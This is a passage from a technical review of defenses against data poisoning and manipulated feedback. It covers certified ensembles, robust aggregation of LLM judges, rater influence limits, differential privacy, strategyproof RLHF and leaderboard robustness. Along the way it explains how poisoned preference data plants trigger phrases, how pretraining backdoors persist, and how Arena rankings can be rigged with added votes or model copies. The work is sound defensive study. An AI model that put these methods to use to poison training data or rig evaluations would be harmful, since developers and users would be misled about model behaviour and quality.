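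In the phrase version, each model writes several tokens, and the vote is on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes a fifth as many rounds, and Ghitu and Wicker found the certificates about as strong as with single tokens. Longer phrases make the models more likely to choose different wordings, which splits the vote and weakens the certificate.

The multi-turn version covers several prompts or turns of a conversation together. An attacker must use the same k changes against all of them, and the records that best change one answer may not be the best for another. The certificate limits how many answers the attacker can change but does not identify which ones. If the attacker cares about only one prompt, the developer must still rely on that prompt's individual certificate.

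### Certified tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of a model with about one billion parameters on each shard, and treated any valid tool call other than the correct one as harmful. The median certificate was 249 changes (0.5% of the data), the most that 500 shards allow. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

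A certificate of 249 requires almost all 500 models to agree, which they did on at least half of the test cases. A shard of 100 examples cannot include all 150 tools, so some of this agreement probably comes from the original model that all the copies share. Ghitu and Wicker report accuracy and certificates separately, so a certified tool call may still be the wrong one.

Generating a response with all 500 models took 150 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require just as much computation. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers, the models could share most of the computation and responses were about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes. The method could suit rare, high-stakes actions such as bank transfers if it were more accurate, but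 it needs too much computation for ordinary conversation.

### Certified preference training

The results were much weaker for preference data. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset into 20 shards and trained three small language models on each with DPO. The table shows how much of the text had a stability certificate. In the last column, the models vote again between the two leading tokens, which strengthens the certificate.

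| Model | First token certified, k = 1 | First token certified, k = 9 | Certified tokens, k = 1 | Certified tokens, k = 9 | Certified tokens, k = 9, with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.45 | 1.3 |

With 20 shards, the largest possible budget is k = 9, which requires a unanimous vote without a run-off. At that budget, the certified part of a response averaged less than one token for all three models, and the run-off raised the average above one token only for Qwen.

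Nine records are also a tiny share of the dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced it, lists about 162,000 comparisons, so k = 9 is about 0.006%. Rando and Tramèr's smallest successful attack on a reward model, which used data from the same source, changed 212 comparisons. Certifying an output against that many changes would require a unanimous vote among at least 425 models, each trained on only 100 comparisons from Rando and Tramèr's dataset.

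The validity certificates were stronger at small budgets. The target was an unsafe response from the dataset. For every model, there were at least 99% of prompts on which an attacker could not force the first token of that response at k = 3. At k = 9, this share fell to between 26% and 55%. These figures apply only to the exact wording of the target response. An attacker can target the same advice in other words, and the developer would need a certificate for each version.

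Ghitu and Wicker also report more than 90% validity at k = 9, but this is for the multi-turn version, applied to batches of 100 prompts. The figure needs checking. At k = 9, considering the prompts together raised first-token validity by 44 to 69 percentage points but changed first-token stability by less than one point. Such a large gain is surprising because an attacker who controls nine of the 20 models controls nearly half the votes on every prompt. The printed formula also lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the target, but its proof excludes exactly those models.

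### A practical attack on the ensemble

Sharding can weaken even an attack that the certificate does not cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make a model mention a particular subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured success as the increase in how often the subject appeared, compared with a model trained on clean data. With a single model, success ranged from 1% to 49%, depending on the model, subject and sampling temperature. With the ensemble of 20, it was lower in all 24 comparisons and never exceeded 6%. In the worst case for a single model, the ensemble reduced success from 48.9% to 5.7%.

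Every shard contained poisoned records, so the certificate guaranteed nothing here. Voting cannot remove a behavior that most of the models have learned, so the improvement suggests that the individual models learned it only weakly. Each trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and saw about a twentieth as many poisoned records. The number of poisoned records often matters more than their share of the data. Training a single model for 250 steps on one shard would have shown how much of the improvement came from voting, but Ghitu and Wicker do not report this comparison. An attacker who knew about the ensemble might also choose different records.

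### Unchanged but still unsafe

A certified output can still be unsafe, because honest data can teach a model to give harmful answers. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness portion of the dataset that Ghitu and Wicker used. They judged 43.7% of the responses preferred by raters to be harmful; the raters had usually chosen these because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, and 11.8% were acceptable. Models trained on such data could all agree on a harmful answer, which would then receive the largest possible certificate.

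The certificate also requires a clean base model. Ghitu and Wicker consider only attacks on the data used for fine-tuning or preference training. If an attacker plants a backdoor during pretraining and it survives later training, as Hu and colleagues' backdoor did, every copy has it, and a prompt containing the trigger may produce a unanimous vote for the attacker's output. Sharding the pretraining data as well would require training each base model separately on a small part of the text, which would be extremely expensive and make each model worse.

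### Feedback that arrives in rounds

A certificate that covers k changed records may not protect against an attacker who submits k false ones if the developer collects feedback while updating the model. About 22,000 of the comparisons in the Helpful and Harmless dataset came from a five-week period in which Anthropic updated its models roughly every week. A false record in the first week could change the responses that honest raters compare in the second. The dataset would then differ from one collected without the attack by many more records than the attacker submitted.

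*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can watch the model during training and adapt. At each training step, the model receives a record from the attacker with probability ε and an honest record otherwise. The certificate is an upper limit on the attacker's average success over a long period, whatever strategy the attacker uses. For example, suppose a system keeps a running average of scores and the attacker always submits a score 10 standard deviations above the true mean. The average then settles 10ε standard deviations above the true mean, or 0.1 standard deviations for ε = 1%. The certificate also covers attackers who change their scores in response to the current average.

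Bose and colleagues worked out certificates only for estimating a mean and linear classifiers. They also applied the method to a linear reward model on HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses, and found that a poor choice of learning rate and regularization made the model much easier to attack. The certificate limits only the average loss, and it assumes that honest records always come from the same distribution, which is not true when the raters' task changes with the model.

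### Certified sets of labels

Sharding can also protect a classifier's uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For an uncertain case, a safety judge could return both "safe" and "unsafe", and the developer could send the case to a person. The method uses separate labeled examples, called calibration data, to decide how large the sets must be, so false labels in the calibration data can make the judge look more certain than it should.

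Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, shard the training data, the calibration data or both, and combine the results by voting. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images, more than 93% of the prediction sets were guaranteed not to lose a label if an attacker changed any four of those images. When the attacker could change four training images instead, only about 34% of the sets had this guarantee, even with 100 training shards. A changed training record is harder to defend against because it can affect both the calibration and the prediction. The average set also grew from 0.9 labels to 3.2. The method is therefore more useful for protecting a small calibration set than for protecting the judge's training data.

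Some simple classifiers can be certified without training separate models. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a few labeled examples and with a text description of each class. The method ignores the largest and smallest distances, so a few poisoned examples can have only a limited effect. On one image dataset, 92% of predictions were both correct and certified against three poisoned examples. Like the reward head, this method needs a trusted model to compute the features.

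### Sharding by rater

Raters usually supply many records each, so a certificate for k records may not protect against even one dishonest rater. In the early collection of the Helpful and Harmless data, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the comparisons. If that share held for the whole dataset, they would have supplied an average of about 6,500 each. Random assignment to 20 shards would put about 320 of one such worker's comparisons in every shard. One dishonest crowdworker could then influence all 20 votes, and the certificate would not apply.

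The developer can fix this by putting all of a rater's records in the same shard. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for federated learning, in which many users' devices train a shared model. It assigns each user to a group by a fixed user ID and trains one model per group, so a malicious user can affect only one vote. With 1,000 users in 500 groups, the ensemble was guaranteed to classify at least 81% of handwritten digits correctly even if 100 users were malicious.

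For feedback data, it matters a lot whether the developer splits shards by record or by rater. If shards are split by record, a 14–6 vote certifies an output against three compromised records, or 0.002% of the Helpful and Harmless dataset. If they are split by rater, the same vote certifies it against three compromised raters, who could have supplied about 12% of the data. However, votes may be closer when shards are split by rater, because each model learns the preferences of fewer people. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so models trained on different raters could often disagree.

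The certificate then covers a certain number of corrupted accounts, so a person who controls several accounts may control several votes. Protection against an intruder at a vendor requires one shard per vendor. Certifying an output against one corrupted vendor requires a lead of three votes, so the two vendors behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* would not be enough. A developer would need at least three vendors, and with exactly three the vote would have to be unanimous.

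## Combining judges and limiting what one rater can change

Developers often ask several language-model judges to score the same answer and then average the scores. Averaging works well when the judges make small, unrelated mistakes. But a judge can also return malformed text that the software reads as a score of zero, or give nearly every answer top marks. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes replacing the average with the geometric median, which a minority of such judges cannot move far.

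### The geometric median

When judges score an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, each judge's scores form a vector. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of these vectors. With only one attribute, it is the ordinary median. With more, no general formula exists, but a method called the Weiszfeld iteration finds it quickly:

1. Start at the average of the vectors.
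2. Weight each judge by 1 divided by the distance from its vector to the current point.
3. Move to the weighted average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point barely moves.

Suppose two judges score an answer (3, 3) and (3, 4), and a third judge's malformed output counts as (0, 0). The average is (2.0, 2.3). The first round moves this point to (2.4, 2.7), and later rounds bring it to (3, 3).

The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half because every judge pulls on it with the same strength, however far away that judge's score vector is. If fewer than half of the judges report absurd scores, the combined pull of the others is stronger and keeps the median near their scores. Half or more of the judges, acting together, can move it anywhere. A panel of three can therefore withstand one false judge but not two.

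If one of three judges is compromised and the other two are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within 1.15r of the truth. Taking the median of each attribute separately is simpler and keeps the result within 1.41r, so the choice between the two methods matters little for a small panel.

### Is the error of an average really unbounded?

Acharya and colleagues prove that averaging has unbounded bias if even one judge sometimes fails, however many judges there are. In their proof, the failing judge can report any number, such as a million on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer can prevent this by clipping each out-of-range score to the nearest allowed one. The average over a whole test then moves by at most ε times the range of the scale, or 0.2 points for ε = 5%. For a single answer, one failing judge out of three can still move the average by as much as 1.33 points.

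Real judges rarely gave scores far outside the scale. The lowest score that Acharya and colleagues published was −1, on a scale from 0 to 4.

Their experiments used 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters and three benchmarks: HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback. They formed panels of three judges and replaced up to 50% of the judges' score vectors with false ones. The table compares the typical error (root mean square) of the geometric median with that of the average.

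| What replaced a judge's scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Geometric median up to 6.4% worse, typically 0.9% |
| Zero on every attribute | Within 0.3 points of each other |
| The true scores, reversed on the scale | Within 0.3 points of each other |
| The lowest or highest score, at random for each attribute | 1.18 for the geometric median, about 1.45 for the average (30% replaced) |
| Huge out-of-range scores | 9.2 for the geometric median, 4,951 for the average (40% replaced) |
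| The true scores plus moderate random noise | Average slightly better |

The huge scores produce the largest difference, but clipping would remove most of it. Even the geometric median's error of 9.2 is larger than any error that clipped scores could produce on this scale. The random extremes are better evidence for the geometric median, because those scores are within the allowed range.

In the noise test, all the methods became more accurate as true scores with added noise replaced more of the judges' own scores. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the judges' ordinary errors must have been larger. Malformed output was much rarer, averaging 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, although the smallest judge failed on 33% of one multilingual set.

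A panel with 38 billion parameters in total also had a lower error (1.18) than a single judge with 675 billion (1.55). In that comparison, 30% of every judge's scores were replaced, which amounts to assuming that the largest judge fails as often as the smallest.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, simulated attacks on scores limited to a scale from 0 to 10. The median and the trimmed mean followed the reference scores more closely than the average did. They also tested a rule that increases an evaluator's weight, up to a cap, when its score is within five points of the consensus. An attacker who shifts every score by four points can therefore eventually reach the same maximum weight as an honest evaluator.

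### The error bound for a small panel

Acharya and colleagues also prove a bound on the geometric median's error. Suppose N judges score d attributes, each judge fails with an average probability of α, and the other scores vary around the truth with a spread of σ. For any margin β such that α + β is below one half, the error is at most

(1 − α − β)/√(1 − 2α − 2β) × σ × (C√d + √(log(2(1 − α)/β)/c))

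with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where C and c are unspecified constants. For three judges, this probability cannot exceed 31%, because β must be below one half. With α = 5% and β = 0.35, it takes 49 judges to reach 95%.

The paper shows that no method can guarantee an error below the order of σ(√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)). According to the paper, the two bounds depend on √(d/N) in the same way, but the upper bound does not shrink as N grows or approach zero as α does. The theorem therefore shows that a false minority cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far, but it is a poor guide to the accuracy of a real panel.

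### Judges that fail together

The bound assumes that judges fail independently, but their failures are correlated. Acharya and colleagues counted a judge as failing when its scores were more than a set distance from the reference scores. The average correlation between two judges' failures was 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the benchmark and the distance.

Suppose a panel has three judges that each fail on 5% of answers. Half of the time, a common cause makes either all three fail or none, and the other half of the time they fail independently. The correlation between their failures is then 0.5, and at least two judges fail on 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.7% ≈ 2.9% of answers, compared with 0.7% if they always failed independently. Adding more judges never brings the rate of majority failure below 2.5%.

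The correlation alone does not determine the risk. Three judges with the same failure rate and correlation could produce a false majority on anywhere from 2.6% to 7.4% of answers. The worst case occurs when judges nearly always fail in pairs, because two failures decide the vote. The panel is then wrong more often than a single judge. An attacker who can choose which judges to mislead on each answer would aim for this pattern.

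Acharya and colleagues extend their theorem to correlated judges by replacing N with an effective number of judges,

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. The bound then holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(β²N_eff), which is above zero only if N_eff exceeds 4. But N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2 when ρ is 0.5, so no number of judges is enough. The paper accepts that the result is uninformative for three judges and suggests that 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and β = 0.2 would do better. With that β, however, N_eff would have to exceed 25, and a correlation of 0.2 limits it to 5.

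Two other studies measured how much shared errors weaken a majority vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses where the better one was known. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

| Panel and test | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Accuracy of the majority | If errors were independent |
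|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% | 98% |
| The same three judges, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 68.0% | 80% |
| Three Gemini models, RewardBench | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% | 95% |
| Nine models, natural language inference | 68% | 0.39 | 72.0% | 94% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the judges' majority vote was less accurate than the average individual judge. Unanimous verdicts were also unreliable. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

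Part of the measured correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If three judges each erred independently on 4% of comparisons, and 4% of the labels were wrong, the judges' measured correlation would be 0.46, close to the value for the best judges in the table. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed their estimate, but they tested this on weaker judges. Those judges disagree with the labels so often that a few more wrong labels matter less.

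Choosing judges from different companies does not prevent correlated errors. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mixing strong and weak judges helped more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, N_eff rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on RewardBench, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three best judges.

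More sophisticated ways of combining votes helped little. Kohli tried methods that estimate each judge's reliability, and the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one whose judges were independent. Hossain and colleagues designed two filters to discount shared errors, but neither passed their tests in any of 11 factuality and coding tasks.

An attack can reduce the correlation between judges' votes, so a low correlation does not prove safety. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated among judges that tend to favor a response because of its position. As these errors increased, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and N_eff rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the verdicts with the most support fell to 79%.

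Errors that judges share also make small differences between models look more certain than they are. In tests of 100 comparisons, counting each of ten judges' votes as separate evidence gave a statistically significant result 79% of the time, while counting each comparison once gave one 52% of the time. A developer should therefore count each comparison once and use trusted labels to measure the error rate of the panel's final verdict.

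### Limiting each rater's influence

Panels usually score every answer, but on a public platform many items attract only a few raters. An attacker who controls all of an item's raters can set its median score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits how much any rater can change a score, without trying to identify which raters are honest.

A scoring method is L-Lipschitz resilient if deleting everything one rater submitted changes no item's score by more than L. Any F dishonest raters can then move a score by at most F × L. The average and the median both lack this property, because when an item has only one rater, that rater completely determines its score.

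One method that has it, the quadratically regularized median, chooses the score z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − θ| over all raters,

where θ is a rater's score. Each rater pulls z toward their own score with the same strength, while the first term pulls it back toward zero. For example, with L = 0.1, ten raters who all give an item 1 bring its score to 1. If five attackers then give it −1, the score falls to 0.5, the largest change that the guarantee allows. If the item had 1,000 honest ratings of 1, the five attackers would not change the score at all. On an item that nobody else has rated, they could only bring the score to −0.5.

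Allouah and colleagues use this median in a full scoring system, Mehestan, which also corrects for raters who use the scale differently:

1. Rescale each rater's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Compare raters on the items they have in common, and stretch or shrink each rater's scores to match the others.
3. Shift each rater's scores up or down in the same way.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each item with the regularized median.

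Attackers can interfere with the adjustments as well as the final step, so Mehestan uses a stricter limit of L/7 within the calculation to keep one rater's total effect below L.

This protection costs accuracy when an item has few raters. With L = 0.1, if 20 raters all give an item an adjusted score of 1, its final score is only 0.29, and it takes 70 raters to reach 1. To guarantee that Mehestan recovers preferences on which everyone agrees, each item needs more than

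(8/L) × (largest difference in quality/smallest difference in quality)²

raters. With five evenly spaced levels of quality and L = 0.1, that is 1,280 raters per item, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five annotations per sample. The proof also requires every two raters to have at least two items in common, which rarely happens when a developer spreads a large dataset among thousands of people.

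In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, a limit of L = 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and made Mehestan much more resistant to attackers. But when honest raters scored very few items, a simple median of rescaled scores did better than Mehestan.

Tournesol, a platform whose users compare videos, has used this approach on real ratings. *Solidago* (2022) describes an experiment on Tournesol data, limited to the 484 videos with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors. The researchers also raised L to 100 to reduce the effect of having few ratings, but a value that high in practice removes the protection. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves a similar limit for an earlier stage of the same system. If users express preferences on a bounded scale, changing one comparison has only a limited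 effect on that user's own scores.

Such limits suit a public voting system where many people rate each item better than a paid labeling project where only three do. Like certificates from sharding by rater, they apply to each account rather than each person.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy also limits influence, but on the probability of an outcome rather than the size of a change. Researchers developed it to publish statistics about a database without revealing whether a particular person's record was in it, and later applied it to training models. Training is differentially private with parameter η if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^η. Changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kη).

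| Changed records (k) | Largest increase, η = 0.1 | Largest increase, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 22,000 times | 2.7 times |
| 250 | 72 billion times | 12 times |

Suppose training on clean data would produce a certain backdoor once in a million runs. With η = 0.1, an attacker who changes 20 records can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million. With 100 records, the limit is 2.2%. With 250, the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed for their attack, there is no useful limit. Like a certificate from sharding, the guarantee covers unknown triggers but not harmful behavior that clean data would also produce.

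To train a model privately, developers usually limit the size of each record's gradient and add random noise at every step. With most such methods, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^η, plus a small extra probability, δ. For k changed records, the extra probability grows to δ(e^(kη) − 1)/(e^η − 1). With η = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, it is 0.006% for 20 records but 21% for 100.

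A smaller η gives more protection but requires more noise. Allouah and colleagues point out that adding noise in proportion to L makes Mehestan differentially private. For one published score, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of L/η. With L = 0.1 and η = 0.1, that is one point, which may be about as large as the difference between the best and worst items. Publishing many scores requires even more noise.

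For a language model, differential privacy is therefore most useful against an attacker who controls a few dozen records. If each rater supplies many records, the developer should limit each rater's total gradient rather than each record's, so that k counts raters.

### Raters who gain by misreporting

Even a rater with no malicious intent may submit false records, exaggerating their preferences if that makes the model more likely to share their tastes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that ordinary reward learning can create this incentive. When raters have different preferences, this method in effect ranks responses by how often they beat the others, a rule called the Borda count. A rater who likes response A best and B second can help A by pretending to dislike B.

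Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how to remove raters' incentive to misreport their preferences. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can increase their own expected reward by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. An approximate version allows a small gain. Both versions limit dishonesty, but a rater who really wants a dangerous model can still cause harm by reporting that preference honestly.

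The simplest example has two responses and two features. Response A has half a unit of each feature, while response B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 values only the first feature, and rater 2 only the second.

| | Rater 1 reports honestly | Rater 1 claims to dislike the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total for A | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
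| Reported total for B | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 |
| Response chosen | A | B |
| Real value to rater 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Real value to rater 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

By lying, rater 1 gains a quarter of a point and rater 2 loses half a point. In another example, one rater claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values and makes the final policy almost worthless to everyone. This works because the other raters have weak preferences and the method gives more weight to strongly stated ones. Rescaling each rater's preferences to the same strength would make that attack harder.

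Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any completely strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must either follow one fixed voter or have at most two options that can ever win. Suppose a method always follows the same one of 100 raters. That rater's favorite response may be worthless to the other 99, even though another response is almost as good for that rater and excellent for everyone else. The method then gets about 1% of the possible reward.

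To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept approximate strategyproofness and add an assumption about what a policy can do. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's reward weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Find the range of weights that are consistent with those comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, considering every combination of weights within their ranges.
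4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The median removes most of the reason to exaggerate. A rater who wants more humor already pulls the median upward, and claiming to want much more has no further effect. The algorithm assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which prevents raters from gaining by misreporting one feature to influence another. The example with two responses violates this assumption because more of one feature means giving up the other. Language models often face similar trade-offs, such as between brevity and detail.

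The most a rater can gain by lying is of order κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how well those comparisons cover the possible policies. The bound on the loss of average reward is much larger, at about

√(d/k) + κk√(d/n).

With four features that each range from −1 to 1, κ is at least 1. If we ignore other constants, 400 comparisons per rater limit the gain from lying to 0.1 points. To reduce each part of the loss to 0.1 points, the developer would need 400 raters and 64 million comparisons from each. For a very small preference model, a developer could therefore collect enough comparisons for the incentive guarantee, but not enough to guarantee the policy's quality.

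The proof of the quality guarantee also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of raters grows, but when opinions are lopsided, the two can stay apart no matter how much data is collected. Suppose 60% of raters slightly like jokes, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly dislike them, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the algorithm includes as many jokes as possible, but the average is −0.34, so the policy with the highest average reward would include as few as possible. Using the median discourages exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, but it also lets a majority with a mild preference override a minority that cares much more.

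## Model leaderboards under manipulated votes

Companies have a strong motive to misreport preferences when public votes decide how their models rank. The best-known voting leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site uses all the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model, then ranks the models by score.

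### Accurate scores, fragile ranks

On Arena's scale, a lead of g points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)). A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of two points gives 50.3%. Suppose two models two points apart meet 10,000 times and the better one wins 5,029 times. The estimated gap is accurate to within about seven points, or one percentage point of win rate, but an adversary who flips 30 of the better model's wins, or 0.3% of the votes, reverses the order.

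When a leaderboard has many models, a small share of all votes can be a large share of one model's votes. If 129 models have 200 votes for every pair, the total is about 1.65 million. An average model takes part in 25,600 votes and wins 12,800, which is less than 0.8% of the total. An adversary who can flip any 1% of the votes could turn all of that model's wins into losses. Because even ε = 1% allows this, a leaderboard needs a guarantee for a small number of false votes, k.

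### Simulated attacks

Members of the public can add votes to a leaderboard but can't change other people's. Researchers at Google and four universities simulated adding votes to manipulate rankings in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), using about 1.7 million historical votes. They found that a simple classifier could recognize a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy, so hiding models' names from voters doesn't keep the models anonymous.

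Moving a top-five model by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes (0.06% of the total) in six of eight cases. Near the bottom of the ranking, it took between 126 and 259 votes. Raising one model from fifth to first took 3,127 votes, which was 0.18% of the total but 6.6% of the votes that model already had. The attacker would also have to enter about 206,000 prompts, because the chosen model rarely appears.

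*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on comparisons between other models. A model's score depends on the strength of its opponents, so any vote shifts every score slightly. In simulations with 129 models, hundreds of added votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 added votes, slightly more than 1% of the total, models rose by about ten places on average if the attacker knew every model's identity, compared with about four if the attacker voted only on comparisons that involved the chosen model.

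Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested 55 models on about 100,000 votes. Manipulating less than 2% of the votes could raise a model two or three places, and the largest rise was 20 places, with about 10% of the votes manipulated. They also found two attacks that require no false votes. A company can choose prompts that suit its model, such as prompts in a language the model handles well, or enter extra copies of a model that its own model beats easily.

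The copies work because Bradley–Terry scores in effect rank models by their average win rate, as in the Borda count. In this example, B leads A until someone enters a second copy of C:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Average with two copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45% | 90% | 40% | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| B | 55% | – | 70% | 60% | 61.7% | 63.8% |

In the experiments, adding ten copies of another model to the leaderboard raised one model from 19th place to fourth. A limit on the number of false votes does not protect against this, because every vote can be honest.

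### How the defenses have changed

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a vote-manipulation problem that was disclosed to Chatbot Arena in August 2024. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding CAPTCHAs and logins. Its operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

Such measures mainly raise the cost of an attack. The researchers estimated that without them, the main expense was about $440 to build the classifier. If each account could enter only 100 prompts, the 206,000 prompts in the earlier example would require 2,060 accounts. If repeated prompts were rejected, each new one would cost the attacker about $2.20. The total would be about $450,000 if the rule covered every prompt, but about $6,900 if it covered only the prompts that lead to a vote.

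Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several later changes:

- In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and for prompts that ask a model to identify itself, which affect less than 4%.
- Later that month, it began giving more weight to rarely compared models. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties.
- In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.
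- In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings.
- In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons, after correcting for two biases it had found in them.

The filter for unusual users is the most relevant to an attack, but the changelog does not list how many votes this filter removes. Min and colleagues found that a similar test caught crude attacks, but an attacker who sometimes voted like an ordinary user mostly escaped it and kept most of the benefit. When they discarded votes that contradicted a strong historical preference, the attack still raised models by at least six places. Nobody has published a test of Arena's current filters against such attacks, so we do not know how many false votes would get through.

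The more than 82 million votes that Arena now reports across all its leaderboards do little to protect a new model's score from manipulation. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can be listed once its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, 50 added wins would raise its score by about 17 points. With 25,600 votes, the same 50 wins would raise it by less than one point.

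### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody attacks it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, call a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if removing any share of the votes up to α leaves the same models in the top k places. (Here k is a number of places, not a corruption budget.) Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they use an approximate search:

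1. Fit the scores and list every pair with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the closest.
2. For each vote, estimate how much removing it would change the gap between the two models. The effect is larger for surprising results and for models with few votes.
3. Remove the votes that contribute most to the current order, up to the share α.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

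Removing two of the 57,477 votes in one Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a visitor had preferred a much weaker model's answer to that of a leading GPT-4 model. Searching about 50,000 votes for such influential ones takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a related search that also considers flipped votes. The table shows the smallest number of changes each group found that would alter first place. In the interval ranks, a model ties for first unless another model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own.

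| Leaderboard | Votes | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed, interval ranks (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 | 179 | 12 |
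| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 | – | – |
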